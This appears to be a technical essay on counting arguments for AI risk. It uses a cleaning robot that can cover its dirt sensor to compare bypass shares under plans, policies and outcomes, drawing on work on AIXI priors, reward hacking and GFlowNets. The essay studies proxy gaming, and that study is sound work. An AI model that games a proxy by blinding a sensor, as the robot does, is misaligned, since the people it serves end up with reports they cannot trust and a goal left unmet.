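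A commenter answered that training still samples from those settings, but with a different prior, meaning different starting weights on the settings, which favours broad regions where many neighbouring settings work well. Another commenter cited research suggesting that training has roughly the same biases as choosing settings at random until one gives a low error. Pope replied that any training process can be described as sampling from some prior, so the description yields no predictions until someone specifies the prior. He asked why a prior based on the length of a plan in an existing formal language would describe gradient descent, and why it would describe gradient descent better than it describes human learning.

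This seems to me the most important exchange in the thread, and Pope is right about what the argument needs. Even if the research on random settings is correct, it is about drawing networks. A network with a given setting produces different plans in different situations, and the research doesn't show that it favours plans that are short to write down.

The person who replied next asked why it isn't enough that the two priors differ, since an arbitrary prior unlike ours is unlikely to yield the kinds of plans we make. Pope answered that people's learning biases differ too without making us completely alien to one another, and that training on human data passes on some human biases. Other commenters think a network differs from a person much more than any two people differ from each other. Bensinger also anticipates the point about human data, arguing that a system can predict people without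 being like them, just as one needn't be a cloud to model clouds.

One commenter responds that we could ask a good predictor how a person would carry out the task, and that the plans it predicted would be a very different set from all the plans that would work. It is unclear whether such plans would be good enough to achieve whole-brain emulation. An AI's plans could also be unlike ours without being lethal. The argument for lethality requires that most successful plans be lethal when each is weighted by how likely the AI is to choose it.

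A commenter on Turner's essay defends the count as a first approximation, using the example of two containers of gas connected by an open door. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements have more than 55% of the particles on one side, which explains why a person who closes the door will fail to trap that many there. The commenter considers this a good explanation even though someone could in principle build a device that tracks the particles and opens and shuts the door at the right moments. The commenter thinks the count of programs that produce whole-brain emulation might explain an AI disaster in the same way. Turner replied that even if it did, it would be wrong to blame only the space of programs and not the way people generate them.

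The gas explanation works because particles mix on their own, and almost every ordinary way of closing the door gives the same result. Nobody has shown that different ways of producing powerful plans also give the same result. They don't for the robot's plans, where even changing the amount of time available changes which kind of plan is in the majority.

### The length of the run

The earlier count for five time steps extends to any number of steps, T. Of the 3ᵀ plans, 1 + T leave the reading at "dirty". The bypassing plans number 2ᵀ − 1 with no mopping and T(2ᵀ⁻¹ − 1) with one, so the bypass share is

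(2ᵀ + T·2ᵀ⁻¹ − 1 − T) / (3ᵀ − 1 − T).

With two steps this is 5 out of 6, or 83%. It falls to 45% with five steps and 10% with ten, because longer random plans are more likely to clean the floor by chance. A random plan mops about a third of the time, so a long one will almost certainly mop at least twice, which is enough to clean the floor. The floor then stays clean, and covering the sensor doesn't prevent this.

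The result would be different if mopping were easy to undo. Suppose people keep walking across the floor, so that any step without mopping undoes all the mopping so far. The floor is then clean at the end only if the robot mops in the last two steps, which happens in one plan out of nine however long the run is. The cover still stays on once the robot puts it there, so the bypass share rises towards 8/9 as the run gets longer.

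| Steps | Bypassing plans | Plans that raise the proxy | Bypass share | Share if any cover counts as a bypass | Share if mopping comes undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 16 | 23 | 70% | 83% | 86% |
| 5 | 106 | 237 | 45% | 89% | 88% |
| 10 | 6,133 | 59,038 | 10% | 98% | 89% |
| 20 | 11,534,315 | 3,486,784,380 | 0.3% | 99.97% | 89% |

The fifth column applies the earlier, stricter rule to the same plans as the fourth column, and the share approaches 100% instead of zero. A long random plan will almost certainly cover the sensor at some point, just as it will almost certainly mop twice. In a long enough run, anything that is easy to do by accident and impossible to reverse will probably happen. The share then depends mostly on whether the designer's goal forbids one of those things.

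The share also depends on how difficult the task is. If the floor needs five moppings instead of two, the share at ten steps is 79% instead of 10%. It would still fall towards zero as the number of steps grows, but more slowly.

Nearly every random plan raises the robot's proxy, but hardly any random plan would produce a whole-brain emulation, as Bensinger's case requires, so almost all of his plans are excluded before the count begins. The robot's percentages therefore don't apply to his case. The point about irreversible results does apply, and it supports his argument, because human extinction is irreversible and a long random sequence of powerful actions could cause it at many points. But this holds for random sequences, and an AI that chose its actions deliberately, or stopped as soon as it had finished the task, would cause far fewer such accidents.

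### Weighting plans by length

Bensinger's weighting covers plans of all lengths, so we don't have to choose one length for every plan. On the usual reading, shorter plans get more weight. Suppose we write the robot's plans with four symbols: mop, cover, wait and stop. A plan of L actions followed by "stop" gets a weight of 1/4ᴸ⁺¹. This is its probability if we pick symbols at random until "stop" comes up, so the weights of all the plans add up to 1.

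To work out the bypass share from these random draws, we can first ignore every draw except "mop" and "stop". Each is equally likely to come next, so the chance of two mops before a stop is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is the total weight of the plans that clean the floor.

When we ignore only the waits, the reading stays "dirty" if "stop" comes first (probability 1/3) or if "mop" comes first and "stop" second (probability 1/9). The plans that raise the proxy therefore have total weight 1 − 4/9 = 5/9. Subtracting the 1/4 for plans that clean the floor leaves 11/36 for the bypassing plans, so the bypass share is (11/36)/(5/9) = 11/20, or 55%.

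Adding a fifth symbol that means "mop twice" gives the robot no new abilities, but it shortens the description of one of its plans. A plan written with L symbols before "stop" now has a weight of 1/5ᴸ⁺¹. By the same method, the plans that clean the floor have a weight of 5/9 and the plans that raise the proxy have a weight of 11/16. The bypass share falls to 19/99, or about 19%.

The effect depends on what the fifth symbol means, not only on the number of symbols. If it is a second way to write "wait", the share stays at 11/20. If it is a second way to write "cover", the share rises to 7/11, or about 64%, much as it rose with the second roll of tape.

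The bypass share also depends on the probability of "stop". In the four-symbol language, "stop" comes up a quarter of the time, so the average plan has three actions. If it came up a tenth of the time and the other three symbols were still equally likely, the average plan would have nine actions and the bypass share would be about 29%. Weighting plans by length means choosing how fast the weights shrink instead of choosing a number of time steps.

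A program that tried plans in order of length and stopped at the first success would depend on the language in a similar way. With the original four symbols, it would always find "cover", the only one-action plan that raises the proxy. With the fifth symbol, "mop twice" would be just as short, and the program would need a tie-breaking rule.

Bensinger writes "in any extant formal language", claiming that the choice of language won't matter. The robot example shows that what most plans do can depend on which of two reasonable languages is used, but it doesn't show that this happens with real programming languages and plans for whole-brain emulation. If lethal plans outweighed safe ones by an enormous factor in each of those languages, the differences between them might not matter, but nobody has estimated that factor.

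### The invariance theorem

There is a well-known theorem that seems to make the choice of language harmless. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the universal Turing machine that runs the program, which is an idealized computer able to run any program that any other computer can. The invariance theorem says that switching machines changes the complexity by at most a constant. For any two universal machines U and V there is a number c such that, for every string x,

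K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

To prove this, we can write a program for U that interprets programs written for V. Running this interpreter on V's shortest program for x prints x on U. The combined program is longer than V's shortest program by the length of the interpreter, c, which doesn't depend on x. The same argument works in the other direction with another constant, d.

The constant hardly matters for many purposes. If the interpreter is 100 bits long and the string's shortest program is a million bits long, the difference is 0.01%. The constant also matters little in prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. When the method predicts a computable sequence of zeros and ones, its total number of errors is at most a fixed multiple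 of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. A different machine therefore adds at most a fixed number of errors, however long the sequence is.

A bypass share is a ratio of weights, and the constant can change it greatly. If each extra bit halves a plan's weight, a difference of c bits changes the weight by a factor of 2ᶜ. Going from V to U can multiply a plan's weight by anything from 2⁻ᶜ to 2ᵈ, so the odds of a bypass can change by a factor of up to 2ᶜ⁺ᵈ in either direction. If both interpreters were only 10 bits long, this factor would be about a million. Starting from even odds, the theorem would allow the share to be less than one in a million or more than 999,999 in a million. Interpreters for ordinary programming languages are much longer, so the theorem allows even larger changes.

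These are limits on how much the share could change, and two real languages might give nearly the same share. If every plan became longer by the same number of bits, all the weights would shrink by the same factor and the share wouldn't change. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that every plan's length changes equally. One language may have a short command for something that takes several lines in another, as with "mop twice".

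The theorem doesn't apply to the robot's two languages, because neither can define new commands. A plan with 2n moppings needs 2n symbols before "stop" in the first language and only n in the second, so the difference grows without limit. In a full programming language, one could define "mop twice" once and reuse it, and the definition would add a fixed length to any plan. That length is a small part of a long plan's total. But short plans carry much of the weight, and the definition may add more symbols to them than it saves.

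### When the choice of machine controls behaviour

Leike and Hutter show how badly the choice can turn out for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It needs unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. A commenter under Bensinger's post says AIXI is much closer than a language model to his picture of sampling plans by length.

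AIXI weights hypotheses about the world by length, while Bensinger weights plans by length, so the results on AIXI don't refute his argument. They do show that a theorem that limits the effect of the choice of language on predictions does not necessarily limit its effect on decisions.

In one construction, the dogmatic prior, Leike and Hutter choose any computable policy, such as one that does nothing. They then give very high weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but after the first deviation gives zero reward forever, which they call "hell". The new prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it meets the definition of a universal prior.

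Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold in Leike and Hutter's construction is 0.001. AIXI is then about 99.9% sure that deviating from the chosen policy leads to hell, so it expects less than 0.001 from any other action. It keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.001 from doing so. AIXI could learn that the threat is false only by deviating, because until then the environment with the threat produces the same observations as the ordinary mixture of environments.

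This is also why prediction is safer. A sequence predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed right, so its mistakes move it away from a bad prior, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that gets a point for each bit it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI will follow a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. The problem disappears if AIXI cares only about the next reward, because threats about the distant future then can't affect its choices.

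The machine that produces this behaviour can be close to an ordinary one by the invariance theorem's standard. Leike and Hutter calculate that with a threshold of 0.001, programs for the ordinary machine need at most 10 extra bits to run on the rigged one. Running the rigged machine's programs on the ordinary one takes more extra bits, because the interpreter has to include a description of the chosen policy, but that description is short if the policy is simple.

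A second construction makes AIXI indifferent among its actions. Suppose the agent has a horizon of m actions. Leike and Hutter design a machine in which every program begins with m extra bits that scramble the actions before they reach the environment. Every scrambling has equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of m actions. All policies therefore have the same expected reward.

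The problem also affects measures of intelligence. Legg and Hutter had proposed scoring an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, again giving more weight to those with shorter programs. AIXI gets the maximum score if the test uses the same machine as the agent. If the test uses a different machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

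One can object that nobody would use these machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. They hope their results will help people look for a natural one. Requiring short interpreters to and from some reference machine would exclude many strange cases, but somebody would still have to choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter also report that Markus Müller tried to find natural machines from how easily machines simulate one another, but failed because the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

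*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) confirms that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and suggests adding a method that makes the agent try out different hypotheses. More exploration can help, but it works best when mistakes are reversible. Leike and Hutter note that in one class of environments, where the agent can always recover from its actions, the optimal Bayesian policy eventually performs as well as possible despite its prior, provided the agent looks far enough ahead. But in general, an exploring agent that is guaranteed to overcome a bad prior must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If some of the available plans are lethal, the agent can't safely find out which ones by trying them.

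## Counting policies

Reinforcement learning produces policies instead of fixed plans, which may be a reason to count policies. In the cleaning example, counting policies rather than plans raises the bypass share from 45% to 67%, although the robot gains no new abilities. The increase comes from a policy's instructions for states the robot never enters.

### Kinds of policy

A deterministic policy names one action for each situation. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability, and the agent draws one.

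Policies also differ in the information they depend on. A state-only policy depends only on the current state. A time-dependent policy also depends on the time step, so the robot can wait in a dirty room at first and mop there later. A history-dependent policy can use all earlier states and actions.

Researchers usually call state-only policies stationary, but they don't agree on what "non-stationary" means. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (also known as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*), Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use the word for history-dependent policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses it for time-dependent ones.

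### States the robot never reaches

The robot has six states and three actions, so it has 3⁶ = 729 deterministic state-only policies. Suppose one of these policies has the robot cover the sensor at the first step and then wait until the end. The robot visits only two states, the starting state and the same dirty room with the sensor covered. Changing the policy's actions for the other four states gives a different policy but the same run, so 3⁴ = 81 policies produce this run.

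The same reasoning works for any deterministic world with A actions, S states and a fixed starting state. Consider a course of events, meaning a full sequence of states and actions, in which the agent acts in v different states. It settles v of the policy's S instructions and leaves the others free, so the number of deterministic state-only policies that produce it is

A^(S − v).

There are A^S policies in total, so the course of events has a weight of 1/A^v. Each additional state in which the agent acts divides the weight by A. This resembles weighting plans by length, except that only new states add to the length. A course of events in which the agent quickly settles into one state and stays there therefore has a large weight. A proof in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also relies on the fact that changing a policy's action in an unvisited state doesn't change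 which states the agent visits.

For the robot, the 729 policies divide up like this:

| What the robot does | Courses of events | States in which it acts | Policies for each course | Total policies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits throughout | 1 | 1 | 243 | 243 | Reading stays "dirty" |
| Mops once, then waits | 1 | 2 | 81 | 81 | Reading stays "dirty" |
| Covers at once and never mops | 2 | 2 | 81 | 162 | Bypass |
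| Covers and mops once, in either order | 4 | 3 | 27 | 108 | Bypass |
| Mops twice and never covers | 2 | 3 | 27 | 54 | Clean floor |
| Mops twice and also covers | 9 | 4 | 9 | 81 | Clean floor |

The last four rows contain the 405 policies that raise the proxy, and 270 of these bypass the goal. The largest group is the 162 policies under which the robot covers the sensor immediately and never mops.

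Only 19 of the 243 plans appear in this table. A state-only policy can't make the robot wait once and then mop, for example, because waiting leaves it in the same state, where it has to wait again. Seventeen courses of events raise the proxy, and if we count each of them once, only 6 (35%) are bypasses. If we count policies instead, bypasses make up two-thirds of the total, because each bypass results from 45 policies on average, while each course that ends with a clean floor results from about 12.

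More policies complete whichever job the robot can finish in fewer states, so settling early doesn't always favour a bypass. If one mopping cleaned the floor and covering the sensor took two steps, there would still be six states and 405 policies that raise the proxy, but only 54 of them (13%) would bypass the goal.

### Giving the robot a clock

A deterministic time-dependent policy has an instruction for each combination of state and time step. With six states and five steps, that makes 30 instructions and 3³⁰ policies, about 206 trillion. A run now settles exactly five instructions, one for each step, even if the robot stays in the same state throughout. Every one of the 243 plans therefore comes from the same number of policies, 3²⁵, and the bypass share is

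(106 × 3²⁵) / (237 × 3²⁵) = 106/237,

which is the plan count again, about 45%.

Counting history-dependent policies gives the same answer. The robot has to choose at 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 possible histories, so there are 3¹²¹ policies, and each plan fixes five of a policy's 121 instructions.

The difference in bypass share between the two kinds of policy grows with the length of the run. Under a state-only policy, the robot has done everything that affects the result within three steps, so the share stays at 67% in longer runs. For time-dependent policies, the share follows the plan count, which falls to 10% at ten steps and 0.3% at twenty. In the twenty-step task, the claim "most policies that raise the proxy bypass the goal" is therefore true for state-only policies but false for time-dependent ones.

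Even that distinction depends on how the designer describes the task. If the state includes the time step, every time-dependent policy becomes a state-only policy, and the share is again the one we get by counting plans. A language model's state is usually the text so far, which grows with every token, so the model never returns to an earlier state while writing. If we listed every deterministic policy as a table of next tokens, each text of a given length would come from the same number of tables.

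We must also decide how to weight stochastic policies, because there are infinitely many of them and most can produce several different runs. One option is to give equal weight to every combination of the three action probabilities in each state. If a robot follows a state-only policy drawn this way, and has chosen a particular action k of the n times it has acted in a state, it chooses that action next with probability (k + 1)/(n + 3). After waiting once at the start, it waits again with probability 1/2, compared with 1/3 in a random plan and 1 under a deterministic state-only policy. Over five steps, the robot raises the proxy with probability 2271/2520 and bypasses the goal with probability 1151/2520, so about 51% of the runs that raise the proxy bypass the goal.

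| Kind of policy | Number of policies | Bypass share with five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, state-only | 729 | 67% |
| Deterministic, time-dependent | 3³⁰ | 45% |
| Deterministic, history-dependent | 3¹²¹ | 45% |
| Stochastic, state-only, equal weight for all probabilities | Infinitely many | 51% of the runs that raise the proxy |

Counting policies requires choosing a class of policies, and that choice matters as much as the decision to count policies instead of plans.

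### When a safe proxy exists

Skalse and colleagues prove general results about proxies and policies without using any weights. They represent both the proxy and the goal by reward functions and rank policies by expected total reward. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if one policy in the set scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A tie on either function doesn't count. If there is no such pair, the functions are unhackable, and moving to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward.

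In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Small inaccuracies in the values can also be harmless. If the attic is worth 1 point, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives one point for each room is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone.

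These examples use eight deterministic policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic state-only policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. (They mention only the second case in their abstract, but the theorem allows both.) Neither case helps a designer much, because a proxy that ranks every policy correctly already captures the goal completely, and a constant proxy can't guide optimization.

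The proof is short for history-dependent policies. If two non-constant reward functions are unhackable, some policy is best on both and another is worst on both. An agent can toss a biased coin at the start, follow the best policy with probability λ and otherwise follow the worst. As λ rises from 0 to 1, its expected score on each reward rises steadily from the lowest value to the highest.

For any other policy, some λ gives the mixture the same proxy score as the policy, and some λ gives it the same true score. If these two values of λ differ, a mixture with λ between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, so the rewards are hackable after all. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies identically.

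In a hallway, tossing a coin once and then always walking left or always right is different from tossing a coin at every step. An agent with a state-only policy, which depends only on the current state, can't do the first because it can't remember the toss. For state-only policies, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that the expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Small changes to a stochastic policy's probabilities can shift these visit counts in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two rewards increase in the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other.

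Considering only policies close to the best or to deterministic doesn't help, because small shifts in every direction are still possible. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives the same theorem differently, from how each policy's value changes when its action probabilities change slightly.

By contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic state-only ones, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative. Two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse, and the reward function at the first tie is the proxy.

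*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this theorem slightly. The theorem fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, as they always do when there are only two policies. The first tie between policies then gives every policy the same proxy value. The correction matters little in practice because the visit counts of larger sets of policies rarely lie on one line.

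These theorems are about whether a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, while the bypass share measures how common bypasses are. The robot with the mop shows that the bypass share can be high even when no pair is wrongly ranked. Suppose the proxy reward is one point for a final reading of "clean", and the true reward is one point for a clean floor. Under a deterministic policy, a clean floor always produces a "clean" reading, so any policy that earns the true reward also earns the proxy reward. No deterministic policy can therefore score higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward, which makes the proxy unhackable. Yet of the deterministic state-only policies that raise the proxy, two thirds bypass the goal. Covering the sensor and mopping the floor earn the same proxy reward, so that reward gives an optimizer no basis for choosing mopping.

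The same sensor is hackable if policies can be stochastic. If the robot mops with probability 0.9 and otherwise waits, the floor is clean after five steps with probability 99.95%. Covering the sensor on the first step raises the proxy score to 100% but gives a true score of zero. The sensor also becomes hackable for deterministic policies if the robot gets a point after every step at which the reading is "clean", because covering the sensor on the first step then earns five points, while mopping on the first two steps earns four. The number of bypassing policies is still 270 with this proxy.

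Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability doesn't mean hacking will happen. A pair of policies counts against a proxy even if the policy with the lower proxy score does something wonderful that an optimizer would never find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies*, which defines hacking relative to a base policy, considers their standard for a good proxy too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a probabilistic version could count the wrongly ranked policies, but note that this seems to require assumptions about how likely an optimizer is to encounter each policy, which amount to a measure over policies.

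### Policies from random networks

Engineers usually represent a policy with a neural network. Even a small network can represent too many policies to list, but one can draw some at random and see what they do. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) did this for five standard control tasks in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*. They used small networks with no hidden layer, one hidden layer of four units, or two such layers. For each design, they generated 10,000 networks, drew every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and ran each network 20 times on each task without training.

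In one task, CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. More than 3% of the networks without a hidden layer solved it, averaging above 195 out of 200, so drawing such networks one after another would take about 33 attempts, on average, to find one that works. Oller and colleagues conclude that the task is too easy to be a good test of sophisticated learning methods.

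This count differs from a count of all tables of instructions, in which the instruction for each state can vary independently. In a network, the same weights determine the action in every state, so instructions for states the agent never reaches can't vary independently. The formula A^(S − v) therefore doesn't apply, and early settling need not have the same advantage.

The measure still depends on how the engineer designs the network. Oller and colleagues found that drawing the weights from a uniform instead of a normal distribution made little difference, but that including biases (constants added to each unit's input) made good policies rarer. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the lowest possible score is −200. Among networks without hidden layers or biases, the top 0.1% scored −144.2 or better. With biases, at least 99.9% of the networks scored −200. In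 a continuous version of the task, which takes 90 points to solve, the best of 10,000 networks with two hidden layers scored 96.1 without biases and 74.2 with them.

A network with biases can represent every policy that the same network without them can, since the biases can all be zero. Adding them therefore kept every good policy available and changed only how often a random draw produced one, much as the second roll of tape changed the robot's plan count.

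Oller and colleagues measured success at the task itself, so their results contain no bypass shares. Their method could produce them if the random networks were run in an environment that records both a proxy and a true score. The bypass share would be the proportion of networks with a raised proxy that miss the goal. It would exactly describe how often an optimizer that guesses weights until the proxy rises would miss the goal.

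It is less clear whether this would also describe an optimizer that learns. Oller and colleagues leave open how well their analysis predicts the performance of learning algorithms. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) based numerical measures of task difficulty on random weights and compared them with trained agents' results. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, 2026) tested two such measures on robot tasks whose relative difficulty was already known, and both contradicted the usual reinforcement learning results. This is a reason to be cautious about bypass shares from random networks too, although a measure can rank tasks badly and still estimate a bypass share well.

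The result also depends on where the random draws are centred. *Neural Thickets* (2026) made 1,000 random changes to the weights of each of several pretrained language models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Changes that improved performance on a task were common near the pretrained weights, and more common in larger models. A change that improved performance on some tasks tended to worsen performance on others.

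Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, dispute the explanation that specialized experts surround the pretrained weights. They left the weights unchanged and added random numbers to the model's scores for possible next tokens. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as changing all the weights. They attribute the gains to producing varied answers, selecting among them and voting. If they are right, the frequency of improvements near the pretrained weights is weak evidence about whether there are specialized policies nearby.

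## Counting outcomes

An outcome is the state of the world when a course of action ends. For the robot with the mop, four outcomes give a "clean" reading, and the floor is dirty in two of them, so the bypass share is 1/2.

Counting outcomes is attractive because the designer's goal is usually a condition on the outcome. Someone who only wants a clean floor doesn't care whether the robot waited at the second step. But this count also ignores how many routes lead to each outcome and how hard those routes are to find. A clean floor with an uncovered sensor makes up a quarter of the count, but fewer than one in 3,000 random twenty-step plans end that way, because the robot must not cover the sensor at any step.

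### Routes to the same outcome

In *Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu (2024) introduces the difference between paths and outcomes with a device that Francis Galton described in 1889. Beads fall through rows of pins, bounce left or right off each pin they hit, and land in bins at the bottom. With four rows of pins and five bins, a bead can take 16 paths. One path leads to each of the outer bins, four to each of the bins next to them, and six to the middle bin. If left and right are equally likely at every pin, a bead lands in the middle bin with probability 6/16. Someone who could see only the bins could not work this out, and would get 1/5 if they treated the bins as equally likely.

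The robot's outcomes also have very different numbers of routes. With five steps, the plans that raise the proxy divide up like this:

| Outcome | Plans that lead to it | Weight if outcomes count equally | Weight if plans count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty, no mopping, covered | 31 | 25% | 13% |
| Dirty, one mopping, covered | 75 | 25% | 32% |
| Clean, uncovered | 26 | 25% | 11% |
| Clean, covered | 105 | 25% | 44% |

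The two counts differ only in that the plan count weights each outcome by the number of plans that lead to it. This weighting turns the outcome share of 1/2 into the plan share of 106/237.

### When two outcomes are the same

The outcome share depends on how much detail we record about the final state. Suppose the robot takes whichever of five covers is on top of a pile, and we record which one it used. Each of the three covered outcomes becomes five and the uncovered one remains one, so the bypass share is 10/16, or about 63%. If we instead record five patterns of polish that mopping can leave on a clean floor, the two clean outcomes become ten and the share falls to 2/12, or about 17%.

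The plan share stays at 106/237 in both cases, because the robot's actions haven't changed. The second roll of tape, by contrast, raises the plan share but leaves the outcome share at 1/2 unless the final state records the colour of the tape. Counting outcomes instead of plans therefore makes the share depend on how the designer describes the result rather than on how the designer lists the actions.

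The two counts become the same when outcomes are described in enough detail. *One Proposal for Every Margin* (2026) points out that states that record their history form a tree, in which each state has only one possible predecessor. If the robot's final state included a log of its five actions, there would be 237 outcomes with a "clean" reading, each produced by exactly one plan, and 106 of them would be bypasses.

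Programs that design molecules face this problem. They often represent a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and number the atoms. Three identical atoms bonded in a triangle can be numbered in only one distinct way, since every pair is bonded. If they form a chain instead, there are three distinct numberings, depending on which number the middle atom gets. Counting numbered graphs therefore gives the chain three times the weight of the triangle.

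*Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025) shows how a program that samples molecules becomes biased when it doesn't account for such symmetries. If it builds graphs one node at a time, it produces too many molecules with few symmetries. If it joins larger fragments, it favours symmetric fragments. In one standard dataset, over half of the molecules have more than one symmetry, so the bias affects ordinary cases. Kim and colleagues correct it by adjusting each graph's reward according to its number of symmetries, which is justified because renumbering the atoms doesn't change the molecule. Two patterns of polish on a floor are physically different, so this reasoning doesn't justify treating them as one outcome.

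### Learning methods that reward variety

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. According to *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), it generally achieves this by putting all the probability on the sequence of actions with the highest return. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, which encourages the agent to explore. At each step, the bonus is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities,

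−Σ p log p,

where the sum covers the available actions. The entropy is zero if the agent is certain to take one particular action and highest if all actions are equally likely.

To see which outcomes such an agent reaches, suppose that the world is deterministic and that the agent gets no reward until the end. It then gets log R(x), where R(x) is a positive score for the final state x. Let p(τ) be the probability that the agent follows a particular route τ from start to finish. This is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so the logarithms of those probabilities add up to log p(τ). The expected total of the bonuses is therefore the entropy of the distribution over whole routes, and the agent maximizes

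Σ p(τ) [log R(x) − log p(τ)],

where the sum now covers all routes and x is the state in which each one ends. At the maximum, the bracket has the same value for every route. If it were higher for one route than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would increase the total. The probability of each route must then be proportional to R(x). If n(x) routes end in x, their probabilities add up to

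P(x) ∝ n(x) R(x).

Deleu derives the same formula by calculating each state's value and showing that the values of intermediate states cancel along a route.

Now let R be 1 for a final reading of "clean" and 0 for "dirty". Since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, the agent never ends with a "dirty" reading. It follows each of the other 237 plans with equal probability and bypasses the goal with probability 106/237. It can do this one step at a time by choosing each action with probability proportional to the number of successful plans that remain after it. Of the successful plans, 80 begin with mopping, 81 with covering and 76 with waiting, so the agent covers the sensor at the first step with probability 81/237. The size of the entropy bonus doesn't affect these figures, because all 237 plans earn the same reward.

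The route counts depend on whether a route is a sequence of actions or a sequence of states. Deleu identifies each action with the state it leads to, so n(x) counts sequences of states. The robot sometimes has several actions with the same effect. Once the sensor is covered, for example, covering it again has the same effect as waiting. If we count sequences of states instead of actions, the route numbers in the table become 5, 20, 10 and 30, and the bypass share is 25/65, or 38%. An agent with a bonus for varying its actions therefore bypasses the goal 45% of the time, while one with a bonus for varying the next state does so 38% of the time.

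### Generative flow networks

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a policy that engineers train to end in each state with probability proportional to its reward, whatever the number of routes. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021), in *GFlowNet Foundations*, explain it with an analogy to liquid flowing through a network. The liquid enters at the starting state and divides among the possible next states until it reaches the final ones. Two conditions fix the amounts:

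- Each final state x receives an amount R(x), so the total entering at the start is Z, the sum of R(x) over all final states.
- At every state in between, the amount flowing in equals the amount flowing out.

The agent chooses its next state with probability proportional to the flow along each connection. Its probability of passing through any state is then that state's flow divided by Z, so it ends in x with probability R(x)/Z. Additional routes to x don't change this probability because the flows along all routes to x add up to R(x).

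In a run of two steps, the robot can reach three states with a "clean" reading: a dirty, unmopped floor with the sensor covered, a dirty floor mopped once with the sensor covered, and a clean floor. One unit of liquid has to reach each state, so three units enter at the start. The unit for the clean floor has to pass through the state where the robot has mopped once. The unit for the floor mopped once can come from that state or from the one where the robot has only covered the sensor, and we can send half a unit through each. The unit for the unmopped floor can come from the covered state or from the one where the robot has done nothing, and we can split it equally too. In total, 1.5 units go through mopping first, 1 through covering first and 0.5 through waiting first.

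| | Maximum-entropy agent | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|
| First action is mopping | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| First action is covering | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| First action is waiting | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Ends dirty and covered, no mopping | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Ends dirty and covered, one mopping | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ends clean | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Bypasses the goal | 5/6 | 2/3 |

The GFlowNet cleans the floor twice as often as the maximum-entropy agent, although both get the same reward for the same final states. With five steps, the GFlowNet ends in each of the four outcomes a quarter of the time. It bypasses the goal with probability 1/2, slightly more often than the maximum-entropy agent, so neither method is safer in general.

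Larger problems have too many states to work out the flows by hand, so engineers train a neural network to approximate them. In a balanced network, Z times the probability of following any complete route forwards equals R(x) times the probability of tracing it backwards from x. One common training method reduces the difference between these two quantities on sampled routes. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) gives R(x)/Z as the exact probability of ending at x in a balanced network and relates any remaining imbalance to the error in the final distribution.

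The number of routes can still affect a GFlowNet by accident. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024) describes a three-node graph in which attaching a new node to any of the three gives the same result. A program that treats these as three different results makes the flow three times as large as it should be. To ignore the number of routes, a GFlowNet has to detect when two routes lead to the same outcome.

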